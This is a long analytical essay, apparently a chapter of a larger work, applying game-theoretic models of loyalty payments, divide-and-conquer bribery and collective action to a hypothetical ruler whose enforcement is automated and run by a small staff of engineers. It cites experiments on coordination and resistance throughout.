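Myerson's remedy is a court, where the ruler's supporters meet, learn how he treats each of them and respond together. In a worked example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. The ruler and each rival have 30 captains. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. If he continues to pay them, his position is worth 100 to him, after discounting future income and allowing for the chance of losing a battle.

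His gain from cheating depends on the power of the court. If the captains find out but can only withhold their support when the next challenger comes, he can keep the full 90 a year until then, which makes cheating worth 360. He would cheat, so nobody would join him. If the captains can instead bring him down immediately, cheating is worth nothing, so he pays, and they can believe that he will. Myerson concludes that a leader competing for power does better with a court that can remove him than without one.

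He could also try paying in advance, which makes each new recruit expensive to replace. In the example, the advance would be five years' income for every captain. Even then, a ruler without a court could credibly keep only a limited number of captains, and none against rivals with 30 captains each.

Under automated enforcement, the ruler's safety measures can therefore damage his credibility. If he scatters his engineers under false names to prevent a stoppage, they cannot find out whether he has cheated a colleague, or punish him together if he has. To make his promises believable, he may have to give them a way to meet and the power to act, which his security chief wants to prevent. In Myerson's model, only the captains' shared expectations about what they are owed stop them from using the same power to demand more.

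A formal committee alone would probably not be enough to constrain a ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers. A council of engineers without system credentials could not enforce anything. Operators who hold them already have some of this access, whether or not the ruler lets them form a council.

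Myerson's captains matter only when a challenger appears, whereas many engineers do work that the ruler needs every week. If he withholds their wages in March, they can stop work in April, so he has little to gain from cheating them on ordinary pay. The risk of being cheated is greater for rewards that come later, such as a pension or lasting protection from prosecution. It is also greater for a developer whose software will run without him once he has delivered it, because the ruler then no longer needs him, just as he no longer needs a captain after the battle.

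Plans to automate the engineers' own jobs would make their loyalty more expensive just as the ruler prepared to do without it. Staff who expect to be out of work soon, whoever is in power, have less reason to care about future salaries. If this lowers d from 0.9 to 0.5, ten operators drawn from 1,000 candidates cost half the budget instead of a tenth.

An administrator with the only set of keys can trust the ruler more than most of her colleagues can, because she can punish a broken promise by herself. But if nobody else could do her job, a new ruler would have to keep her too, so she has nothing to fear from a change. Under the formula, the price of her loyalty is then the entire budget.

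## Can a ruler pay less by dealing with operators one at a time?

In the stripped-down model, the ruler pays every operator the same amount, whatever her colleagues do. If he can instead pay operators differently and make each one's pay depend on what the others do, he may be able to keep a staff that wants him gone while paying them almost nothing. He does this with a divide-and-conquer offer, a set of separate deals that each operator accepts even though all of them would be better off refusing together.

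### Rewards that nobody collects

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) explains the idea with three neighbours who own a green and vote on selling it to a developer. The price is so low that all three would lose by the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive loses nothing, so all three vote yes. Since two votes would have been enough, no single vote was decisive, so the developer owes no compensation and pays three pennies in bribes.

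A ruler can make the same kind of offer. Suppose five operators each value his fall at 10, and three refusals would topple him. He promises each operator 11 if her loyalty is decisive and 0.1 if not. Her loyalty is decisive when exactly two of her four colleagues refuse, because her refusal would be the third.

| Colleagues who refuse | If she stays loyal | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | He survives and she gets 0.1 | He survives and she gets 0 |
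| 2 | He survives and she gets 11 | He falls, which is worth 10 to her |
| 3 or 4 | He falls and she has 10.1 | He falls, which is worth 10 to her |

Loyalty is better in every row, so it is her best choice whatever she expects the others to do. (The last row assumes that she gets the 0.1 in advance, since a fallen ruler can't pay her. If she were paid afterwards, the two choices would be equally good in that row.) All five operators stay loyal, no single refusal would have brought the ruler down, and the ruler pays 0.5 in total. Each operator gets 0.1, although each would have gained 10 if three had refused.

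Talking beforehand doesn't help the operators, because even if they all promised to refuse, each would do better by breaking her promise. The ruler can also make his offers in secret, because an operator's best choice doesn't depend on what the ruler has promised the others.

Here the ruler can pay five operators less in total than he would have to pay one. A single operator who could bring him down alone would want more than 10 to leave him in place. The five accept a total of 0.5, even if staying in power is worth only 20 to him and together they lose 50 when he does.

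The ruler must still be able to pay far more than he actually does. If two operators refused, the other three would all be decisive and he would owe them 33 in total. With other blocking numbers, the most he could owe for decisive loyalty is 11 × W, where W = n − k + 1. If the operators can see that he doesn't have the money, the offer fails.

### When one refusal is enough

If any single refusal brings the ruler down, each operator's loyalty is decisive as long as the other four stay loyal. The ruler must then pay each of the five 11, for a total of 55. Dal Bó's result does not apply here, because it covers every voting rule except unanimity and this ruler needs all five operators.

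The ruler's bill drops abruptly back to 0.5 when k rises from 1 to 2, because one refusal then changes nothing and no operator is decisive while all five are loyal. Requiring a second signature on important commands, which looked like a modest safeguard against an angry administrator, would also cut the cost of loyalty by 99% here. In this model, operators are cheap because the ruler can spare at least one of them, and having few of them doesn't help him if he needs them all.

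Operators who control the system's settings might be able to reverse this. In a variant of the model, the operators hear the ruler's offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity, which would make each of them pivotal. The ruler has to pay enough of them to block the change. With five operators, that costs him about 10 if the change needs all five votes, 30 if it needs three, and 50 if any one operator can make it alone. Real engineers might do something similar by quietly reconfiguring the system to stop unless all five sign, though the ruler would probably treat that as sabotage.

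### Why each signature makes the next one cheaper

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) studies deals between one party and many others when each deal also affects people outside it. One example is a monopolist who pays customers to promise not to buy from a competitor. Each customer who signs makes a competitor less likely to enter the market, which hurts the customers who have not signed. In the same way, each operator who commits herself to the ruler makes a successful refusal less likely for the rest.

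The less an operator would get by refusing, the less the ruler must pay her, so he gains by making refusal less attractive. Segal finds that someone who can commit publicly to any contract will threaten the harshest possible punishment for anyone who rejects it. Each person's answer then matters a great deal, which is implausible in a large group because some people will accidentally fail to answer.

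Suppose one acceptance in 1,000 gets lost. Out of 100,000 policemen, about 100 will seem to have refused, so the ruler can't sensibly treat one missing answer as a rebellion. With 200 engineers, there is an 82% chance that no acceptance is lost. A small staff therefore makes it easier for him to use threats triggered by a single refusal.

*Contracts and Externalities: How Things Fall Apart* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) examines what happens when the deals take time. In its model, people who have not signed are better off the more of them there are. For example, 150 engineers who leave the ruler's service together might negotiate an amnesty, but one who leaves alone probably could not. Genicot and Ray also rule out the possibility that the group loses merely because its members fail to coordinate.

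The group still loses if the ruler can approach each person only once. He first makes good offers to several people at once. After they sign, he approaches the rest one by one on much worse terms, close to the least that anyone without a contract could expect. He has to pay the first recruits well because they could hold out together. Those who remain have fewer allies, and each can foresee that the others will give in.

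If the ruler can return to the same operators repeatedly, they can sometimes hold him off, but they must eventually give in. If they are very patient, this can take a very long time. Even so, their overall payoff stays well below what it would have been if everyone had remained free. Ray, in *Principal-Agent Relationships*, compares the process to an invasion that the agents cannot resist.

The comparison with operators is imperfect because people in this model, once they have signed, stop caring how many others are free. An operator who values the ruler's fall at 10 may still want it after taking his money.

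### Whom to approach first

*Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) models a leader who approaches committee members publicly, one at a time and in any order. Every member cares about the outcome, whether or not they have sold their vote.

Suppose a ruler needs two of three operators to stay in power, which is worth 8 to him. The operators value his fall at 4, 6 and 9. If he can only promise to pay after he survives, he fails, because the two least hostile operators would want 10 between them, more than his position is worth to him.

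If the ruler can pay in advance, he first gives one operator 4. He cannot recover that money, so he would now pay up to 8 for the one other operator he needs. He then goes to the operator who values his fall at 9. She knows that if she refuses, he will pay her colleague 6 and survive anyway, so her refusal would only delay him. If she is patient enough not to care about a short delay, she accepts almost nothing. He keeps power for little more than 4 in total, and he pays the operator who most wanted him gone less than he paid the first.

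If staying in power were worth 11 to him, promises alone would be enough, and he would approach the same hostile operator first. She would sign for almost nothing, because he could do without her by buying the other two for only 10. Once she had signed, he would need only one of the other two, so the second signature would also cost almost nothing.

Chen and Zápal find that a leader has the most difficulty with members who all oppose the policy equally, or with a committee split between strong opponents and people who don't mind. If 200 engineers come from the same few universities and think alike, they may be harder to buy off one at a time than a more varied staff.

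All these models let the ruler make take-it-or-leave-it offers. An engineer he can't replace may be able to set her own terms, and *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2019) examines what happens when agents have that power. The last agents to sign can demand a lot, so the buyer won't pay the first ones much, and negotiations stall from the start. When success is worth a lot to the buyer, the agents would be better off with much less bargaining power. But these agents gain from the project, as employees with a share in a new company would. Hostile operators are closer to the agents in a variant of the model who gain nothing or lose by committing themselves, and there negotiations break down.

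### Cheap loyalty with simpler offers

A promise that depends on what an operator's four colleagues do is hard to explain and check. Dal Bó calculates that a ruler who can pay each operator only for her own loyalty must fully compensate as many operators as he needs. If he needs three of the five, the total is just over 30.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, find that a ruler can pay less when nobody knows exactly how hostile the others are. Suppose three members each dislike a proposal by a private amount between 0 and 1, and two votes are enough to pass it. A buyer who bribes only two members must offer each of them 1, for a total of 2, because either could defeat the proposal and might dislike it by the full 1. If the buyer offers money to all three, each member weighs the bribe against their dislike multiplied by the chance that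 their vote is decisive. That product is never more than 8/27, so a slightly larger bribe wins over everyone, for a total of about 8/9.

For five operators who value the ruler's fall at anything from 0 to 10, the same calculation gives a cost of about 10.4 for buying all five, compared with 30 for buying only the three he needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many people as the buyer needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. They also find that doubling both the committee and the number of votes needed less than doubles the cost. A ruler who halves both his staff and the number of operators he needs would therefore save less than half the cost.

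This discount depends on public offers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a buyer who makes secret offers would be tempted to bribe only as many people as necessary. The members would expect this and ask for the full price. Its example is the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who escaped conviction in 1962 after his associates had approached several jurors. He offered surprisingly little and made surprisingly little effort to hide it. For one juror, support for a promotion was enough. The case fits the model only loosely, because a federal jury must be unanimous, so one bribed juror could have prevented a conviction.

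If each operator's work is worth more when others also work, the ruler may have to pay identical operators differently. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentives, describes such a scheme by Winter. The first person is paid enough to work even if nobody else does, the second enough to work if the first does, and so on, with each needing less than the one before. The survey adds that Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport found a way to lower the cost further by keeping people uncertain about their place in the order.

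*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) works out the best order for a broad class of such problems. The resulting offers remain best under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about how the group will behave. In Chan's application to public goods, the order runs from the person who values the good least to the one who values it most, regardless of how important each person's contribution is. If that holds for operators, the ruler shouldn't begin with the holder of the master keys merely because she matters most to the system.

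### What can go wrong

The five operators stay loyal for 0.5 only if they believe the promise of 11. Dal Bó assumes the buyer keeps promises, perhaps to protect a reputation built over many dealings. But when this scheme works, nobody collects the 11, so the ruler never shows that he would pay it. He would owe the money only after narrowly surviving a revolt, when he might prefer to spend it on replacing his staff.

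If the operators don't believe the ruler, loyalty is no longer the best choice in every row of the table. An operator who expects exactly two colleagues to refuse now gets 10 by refusing and 0.1 by staying loyal, so he refuses. All five may still stay loyal, because nobody gains by refusing alone. But three who trust one another can bring the ruler down, and none of the three would gain by backing out, so it is useful again for the operators to talk to one another.

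The ruler must also be able to tell when an operator's loyalty was decisive. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, the published version of the paper, says that being able to reward decisive votes differently is a key condition. A committee's chair can count votes, but an engineer who leaves a crashed server down can claim she couldn't fix it. If the ruler can observe and reward only the system's survival, he must again pay just over 30.

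The ruler may not know the blocking number either. Suppose the operators think there is a 2% chance that a single refusal would be enough. Leaving punishment aside, an operator who expects the others to stay loyal values refusing at 2% of 10, or 0.2, which is twice what the ruler pays her for loyalty. The promise of 11 doesn't help, because no operator learns whether her loyalty was decisive unless someone refuses. The ruler has to pay each operator a little over 0.2, or about 1 in all. If the chance is 50%, he has to pay about 25 in all.

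The ruler would have to pay more if the operators could make binding agreements with each other. If each operator deposits 12 with someone abroad and forfeits it by staying loyal, he has to pay each of them more than 12 even when her loyalty isn't decisive, and his total cost rises from 0.5 to over 60. Dal Bó shows that members with enough money and a way to enforce their agreements could raise the price as far as they liked, and suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose for legislators. But operators can't ask the ruler's courts to enforce a conspiracy, and he may well find the deposits through his surveillance system.

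Guilt can partly replace a contract in raising the amount the ruler must pay. If staying loyal causes each operator shame equivalent to a loss of 2, whatever happens to the ruler, he must pay about 10 in all to compensate them. Fear of prison lowers the amount and may make even the payment of 0.1 unnecessary.

A rival can also spoil the scheme by bidding for refusals. If she credibly offers 5 to anyone who refuses, the ruler must pay each operator slightly more than 5 to stay loyal, even though no single operator's loyalty is decisive, and his bill rises to just over 25. The rival pays nothing, because nobody refuses. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky 2008) studies two parties that bid in turn. In related models, the first bidder buys more votes than it needs so that winning them back is expensive for the second.

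Dal Bó agrees that a ruler can't control the operators for almost nothing when a rival is also bidding for them, but adds that a rival may never bid. If she has to spend even a little to make offers, she may stay away because she expects the ruler to outbid her. A foreign intelligence service, for instance, would have to find the five operators and reach them secretly before it could offer them anything.

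## Are small groups really easier to organize?

Once the operators stop believing the ruler's promises, three of the five can bring him down if they trust one another enough to refuse together. The security chief expects a small staff to have that trust, based on Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson's argument is good, but it fits some of the operators' possible aims much better than others.

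### Why a large group may do nothing

Suppose a ruler will pay the engineers a bonus of $1 million, divided equally, if one of them demands it. He will also demote whoever makes the demand, which costs her $60,000. On a staff of five, each share is $200,000, so any engineer would gain by making the demand alone. On a staff of 16, each share is $62,500, and the demand is still barely worth making. On a staff of 17, each share is about $58,800, and nobody will make the demand unless her colleagues compensate her, although together they would gain $1 million at a cost of $60,000.

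One member will act alone when her own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, and this can happen even in a large group if the shares are unequal. If the chief engineer gets a tenth of the bonus however large the staff is, she gains $40,000 by making the demand, even if her 199 colleagues risk nothing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

Olson calls a group privileged if it has a member like the chief engineer, who would provide at least some of the collective good by herself. In an intermediate group nobody would do that, but each contribution makes a noticeable difference, so the others can tell when somebody holds back. In a latent group no single contribution is noticeable. A policeman who wants the ruler gone belongs to a latent group if he is in a force of 100,000, whereas a staff of five engineers is probably at least intermediate.

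Oliver and Marwell (1988) explain in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the argument about large groups risks being circular. If a large group is defined as one in which no contribution is noticeable, then the claim that large groups fail follows largely from the definition. Olson therefore made an empirical claim, that the things large groups want usually cost more than any one member's share of the benefit.

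Organizing also takes more work as a group grows. Somebody has to find out who is willing, agree with them on a plan and check that they carry it out. Five people form ten pairs, 200 people form 19,900, and 100,000 people form almost five billion. Nobody has to speak to everyone, but somebody still has to do this work before the group gets any benefit, and the work is itself a collective good.

Olson argues that members of a latent group will act together only if they are compelled to or have an individual incentive to join in. Economists call such incentives selective because they reach only the people who contribute, or only those who don't. A trade union uses one when it gives legal help to paying members, and strikers use one when they stop speaking to a colleague who works through the strike. The wages a ruler pays are a selective incentive to stay loyal. Operators can seldom match that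 money, but they can shun a colleague who keeps working. Shunning hurts more on a staff of 200, where people know who turned up for work, than in a force of 100,000.

### When extra beneficiaries cost nothing

Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's logic only for goods whose cost rises with the number of people who enjoy them. In their example, the members of a university department share computer terminals that cost $500 each. An extra terminal improves everyone's access by a tenth in a department of 10, but by only a hundredth in a department of 100. Buying one is therefore worthwhile to a member only if they value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one.

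A bridge is different because it costs the same however many people cross it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a bridge compares the cost with her own benefit, and neither depends on how many others use it. Also, the only cost that matters is the cost to the people who act. If the ruler promised $70,000 to every engineer instead of dividing $1 million among them, a larger staff would cost him more, but the engineer who made the demand would still lose $60,000 and gain $70,000.

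Larger groups have an advantage in providing goods of this kind because they are more likely to include someone willing to provide them. If one person in 100 is willing, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance is 10% for a group of ten, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000.

A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who chip in for a $125 program and are willing to give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, buying the program takes 25 people. If some would give much more than others, the most generous can cover the cost, and a larger group has more of them. With their uneven distribution, Oliver and Marwell find that it takes 15 contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

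They also cite research on the United States in the 1960s, when riots were more likely in cities with more Black residents and demonstrations were more likely at colleges with more students. This fits their theory, but a small minority can start a riot or a demonstration, so we learn less from this evidence about actions that need a large part of the group.

An enforcement staff could be either kind of group. The ruler's fall resembles the bridge, because an engineer gains no less from it when 30 million other people gain too. But automation changes how many people must act as well as how many could. Suppose one person in 100 would refuse orders whatever the others did. A force of 100,000 police would contain about 1,000 such people, and a staff of 200 engineers about two. If 10,000 police must refuse to halt enforcement, 1,000 are far too few, but two engineers are enough if k is 2.

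If k is 20, however, two engineers cannot stop the system. If the ruler then hired another 1,800 engineers with the same access, he would have about 20 committed refusers, enough to stop it. For a given k, a larger staff is therefore more dangerous to him, and he also has to keep more people loyal, since W = n − k + 1.

The committed refusers still have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell stress that likely contributors need to be connected to each other, but not to everyone else who would benefit. Rich people tend to know other rich people, and the residents who would lose most from a new motorway live next to each other along its route. Twenty engineers who share a control room have a similar advantage over 1,000 policemen in different towns. This supports the security chief only if the engineers share a room.

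### When groups compete for a prize

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that this can be false even when the winners have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. People choose their effort individually, so they can leave the work to others in their group.

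The result depends on how quickly effort gets harder as a person gives more of it. Most people can spare a campaign one hour a week more easily than an eighth hour on top of seven. A large group can get one easy hour from each of its many members, while a small group needs the harder hours too.

Suppose 200 engineers and 25 palace guards lobby the ruler against each other. Solving Esteban and Ray's equations for two groups of these sizes gives the engineers' chance of winning:

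| When a person gives twice as many hours, one more hour costs her | The winners divide a fixed sum | Every winner enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 11% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 74% |
| Four times as much | 67% | 80% |

The 11% figure applies to Olson's case, where a fixed sum is divided among the members. Each engineer gets an eighth of what a guard would get, and no difference in the effort required makes up for it. In the "whole prize" case, the benefit might be a shorter working week, which is worth the same to each engineer no matter how many colleagues also get it.

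Most prizes lie somewhere between the two columns. Let θ be the proportion of a member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows, and let α be the percentage by which the cost of one more hour rises when she increases her hours by 1%. A larger group is more likely to win whenever

θ + α > 1

Only when θ and α are both zero can we be sure of Olson's result for groups of every size.

A higher chance of winning does not make the members of a large group better off. In the bottom row, the engineers win a divided sum twice as often as the guards, but each engineer can expect only a third of 1% of the money, compared with 1.3% for each guard. The engineers might prefer to be a smaller group, even if they won less often.

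Esteban and Ray add that Olson's claim is hard to reconcile with the old advice to divide and conquer. If small groups were always more effective, a ruler who split up his opponents would strengthen them. For operators, one explanation is that splitting a staff leaves each part with fewer than k people.

The model fits a campaign for higher pay better than a stoppage. Hours of lobbying add up gradually, whereas 19 refusals achieve nothing if 20 are needed (k = 20). An engineer also can't contribute only the first, easy hour of a mutiny and leave the rest to others.

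Part of Olson's argument still holds. People tend to contribute less as their group grows, and the group falls further short of what would be best for it. Even slight dilution of the benefit can matter a great deal in a big group. If each member's benefit falls by 7% every time the group doubles, someone in a group of 100,000 gets only about half as much as someone in a group of 200. But if the benefit is not diluted, a larger group usually provides more in total, even though each person does less.

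### Free riding and coordination

We have assumed so far that people are tempted to free ride. Often, though, they would gladly take part and are only afraid of doing so alone, which is a coordination problem. When two people move a sofa, neither wants to lift alone, but each will lift if the other does.

Operators can face either problem, depending on how many of them are needed. If the ruler will fall only if all five refuse, an engineer who is sure the other four will refuse has no reason to stay out, because the attempt would fail without her. If three are enough and three have already refused, a fourth can keep her salary and the ruler will still fall.

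Economists have studied coordination with a game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings depend on her own number and on the lowest number anyone in the group picks. The numbers stand for effort, and one lazy player holds everybody back. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, reproduce the payoffs that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used in 1990. Every step up in the group's lowest number adds 20 cents to each player's earnings, and every step up in a player's own number costs her 10 cents. For three of the seven numbers, that gives:

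| A player's own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Nobody gains by picking a lower number than everyone else, so no player is tempted to free ride. All the players want everyone to pick 7. But a player who picks 7 earns only 10 cents if someone else picks 1, whereas picking 1 guarantees her 70 cents.

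Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several experiments with such games. The players could not talk to one another. By the fifth round, the groups had reached these outcomes:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone picked 7 | Someone picked 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
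| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In all seven of the largest groups run by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, the lowest number chosen was 1 from the fourth round onwards. Of their 14 fixed pairs, 12 settled on 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty, or players' uncertainty about what the others will do.

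This uncertainty grows with the size of the group. If a player expects the lowest number to be either 7 or 1, picking 7 pays better than picking 1 only when she thinks it more than 50% likely that everyone else will pick 7. If she is 90% sure that each other player will pick 7, she picks 7 in a pair. But in a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others pick 7 is only 23%, so she picks 1, and the others may reason the same way.

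These results support the security chief's view of small groups, but they don't help his case much when the group is 200 engineers. Coordination was already rare in groups of three and absent in groups of six. Cutting the staff from 100,000 people to 200 still leaves it far larger than the groups in which strangers managed to coordinate without talking.

But engineers know each other, which may matter as much as the size of their group. Devetag and Ortmann note that pairs reached the best outcome when the same two people played together repeatedly, but not when partners changed each time. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. In other experiments they review, players did better when success paid more, when they had more rounds, or when they could raise their chosen numbers in smaller steps. Operators might also start with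 small steps, such as slowing repairs before openly refusing. The ruler can counter this by punishing even small acts severely.

The game is also unusually demanding because one person can spoil it for everyone. Suppose that people decide independently. If a plot needs all 20 of its members and each is 90% sure of each of the others, the chance that the other 19 all act is 14%. If a plot instead needs any 20 of 200 engineers to refuse, an engineer who refuses can be about 99% sure of success even when each of her colleagues has only a 15% chance of refusing. Spare members make a plot much safer, but they also make free riding tempting, because in this example her own refusal has less than a 1% chance of deciding the outcome.

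### Does it help to start small?

Weber wondered why large firms manage to coordinate when large laboratory groups do not, and tested whether a large group could coordinate if it started small and grew gradually. Two people played the number game for several rounds, and others then joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12 players. The payoffs were 40 cents lower than in the original game, so a player who picked 7 when someone else picked 1 lost 30 cents.

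In nine of these groups, the newcomers knew the lowest number from every earlier round. When the nine groups first reached 12 members, everyone in three of them was still picking 7. In three others the lowest number was between 3 and 5, and in the remaining three it had fallen to 1. The lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12 people. In all three groups whose newcomers did not know the history, it fell to 1 before the group had more than eight members.

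Weber had few groups, so the advantage of informed growth was only weakly significant when each group counted as a single observation. But no earlier experiment had produced a group of this size in which everyone picked 7. The result suggests that a conspiracy should begin with two people who have already taken a risk together, then add others who know that the first two kept their word. But under surveillance, every newcomer who learns this history could also report it.

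Competition between groups can also help. In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) paired groups of seven to play the same game. When only the group whose lowest number was higher got paid, players picked 5.3 on average over ten rounds, compared with about 3.5 in groups that did not compete. Just telling players how another group was doing had no such effect.

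Part of the explanation may be that competition removed the safe option. A player who picked 1 could no longer count on earning 70, because her group might lose and get nothing. A ruler could create a similar situation by mistake if he announced that he would replace all 200 engineers next year, because staying loyal would no longer protect any of them. Removing the safe option is not the full explanation, however. Players still averaged 4.5 when the losing group kept its ordinary earnings and the winners only got a bonus, although that gain was less certain statistically.

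The more recently published *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller, 2024) examines a single decision rather than repeated play. It analyses the choices of 718 Austrian pupils aged 9 to 18, whom the researchers tested in 2009. Each pupil chose between a safe 8 points and a risky option that gave 9 or 13 points if everyone in the group chose it, but 1 or 5 if anyone did not. The pupils did not know who was in their group.

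In pairs, 31% of pupils chose the risky option, compared with 11% in groups of five. Similarly, 46% of those in pairs expected their partner to take the risk, but only 20% of those in groups of five expected all four others to do so. When the reward for success rose from 9 points to 13, the share taking the risk in pairs increased from 18% to 52%, but the researchers found no reliable effect in groups of five. If operators behave similarly, a larger reward may persuade two conspirators but not five. However, the stakes in this experiment were small, and most pupils chose the safe option even in pairs.

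### When people can leave it to others

The number game leaves out free riding, so we need another type of experiment to see how size affects a group whose members are tempted to hold back. At the University of Nottingham, 364 students each received 20 tokens in every round and could keep them or put them into a common fund. In one version, a token in the fund earned every member of the group, including the giver, three-quarters of what a kept token earned its owner. Each player therefore earned the most by keeping everything, even though the group as a whole earned the most if everyone gave everything.

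Over ten rounds, pairs put 72% of their tokens into the fund, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. Groups of every size gave between 71% and 77% in the first round, but giving then fell faster in the larger groups.

The effect reversed when the fund was less generous. When a token in the fund earned each member only three-tenths of what a kept token did, groups of eight gave 23% and groups of four gave 11%. A likely reason is that a gift does more good in a larger group. Each token in the fund was worth 1.2 kept tokens to a group of four as a whole, and 2.4 to a group of eight. Earlier experiments of the same kind also mostly found slightly more giving in larger groups.

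Being in a small group did not make the students more willing to start giving, but it helped them keep giving where giving paid well. A small staff of operators therefore probably helps a strike that must last for months more than it helps a stoppage that succeeds or fails in one night. The worst the students could do to each other was keep their tokens, but an engineer who abandons a strike may also inform on the others.

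### Higher pay, a refused order and the ruler's removal

When operators want higher pay, free riding is usually the main problem. A failed demand may lead to demotion but seldom to prison, so an engineer can take part even if she is less sure that her colleagues will join her. If the ruler offers a fixed sum, each engineer's share shrinks as the group grows, as Olson argued, so a small group has an advantage. If the engineers ask for the same percentage rise for everyone, extra colleagues don't reduce what each one gains, and a larger staff may even put more pressure on the ruler. The ruler can undermine either demand by raising pay only for people who did not ask for it.

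Refusing an order is closer to a coordination problem. Suppose the ruler tells his engineers to let the drones fire on a crowd. An engineer who refuses keeps her conscience clear and may avoid prosecution under the next government, and she gets neither benefit if she leaves the refusing to others. She may therefore be willing to refuse, but only if others do too, because the ruler can easily jail one engineer but can't easily jail everyone who knows how to run the system. An engineer who only wants the crowd to be safe can still free ride, since she doesn't need to refuse once enough of her colleagues have.

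Both problems are severe when the goal is to remove the ruler. Say his fall is worth 10 to each engineer, and taking part in a failed attempt leaves her 40 worse off. If the attempt can't succeed without her, she will join only if she is more than 80% sure the others will too. If it can succeed without her, she gets the 10 anyway and may as well stay out. Plotters could reduce the temptation to stay out by promising government posts to those who take part, but each additional conspirator would then leave less for the rest.

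Two administrators who must both sign any command that redirects the drones are the operators most like the successful pairs in the laboratory. Both are needed, so neither can free ride, and they may have worked together for years. An engineer who needs 19 others has a much harder task, even if all 200 engineers want the same thing.

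## Can a ruler stop a small group from coordinating?

A ruler can act before his engineers organize. If he can keep them from finding out what their colleagues would do, even a small staff may stay as divided as a large one. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested how well subordinates can resist a leader who sets them against one another.

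### A leader and two subordinates

In the experiment, three students form a group and one of them is the leader. He can leave both subordinates alone, take money from both, or take it from one and share the proceeds with the other. Half of whatever he takes is lost. The subordinates can stop him only if both resist, so n and k are both 2, and resisting costs each of them 1 whether or not it works. When A is the victim, the payoffs are:

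| Leader | Subordinates | Leader gets | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing | Neither resists | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Takes from A | Neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Takes from A | Only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Takes from A | Only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Takes from A | Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Takes from both | Neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes from both | Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

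If the leader takes from both subordinates, each gains 5 when they resist together, so each only needs to trust that the other will resist. If he takes only from A, B loses 2 by helping. A selfish B will therefore never resist, and an A who expects this won't either. In the first ten rounds, the subordinates jointly resisted 69% of attempts to take from both. Leaders learned from this, and in later rounds more than 95% of their takings had a single victim.

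Some students in B's position resisted anyway, presumably because they disliked what the leader was doing enough to give up money. Cason and Mui varied how long the same three people stayed together and whether the subordinates could exchange a message before deciding. A message could state only whether its sender intended to resist. It bound nobody, and the leader could not read it. These are the averages from round 21 onwards:

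| Same group stays together for | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages | Leader takes money, no messages | Leader takes money, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| Eight rounds | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| A random number of rounds, eight on average | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| All 50 rounds | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |

Messages helped in every row, but mainly when the favoured subordinate promised to resist. The two subordinates resisted together 48% to 70% of the time when both had announced resistance, but less than 4% of the time when only the victim had. Joint resistance also varied widely between sessions, from 0% to 89% across the six in which groups could send messages and stayed together for all 50 rounds.

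Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that joint resistance rose from 15% with restricted messages to 58% when subordinates could write whatever they liked. The freedom to choose their words mattered more than having several chances to state an intention. A ruler who can't stop his engineers from writing to each other may still gain a lot by limiting them to forms and fault reports.

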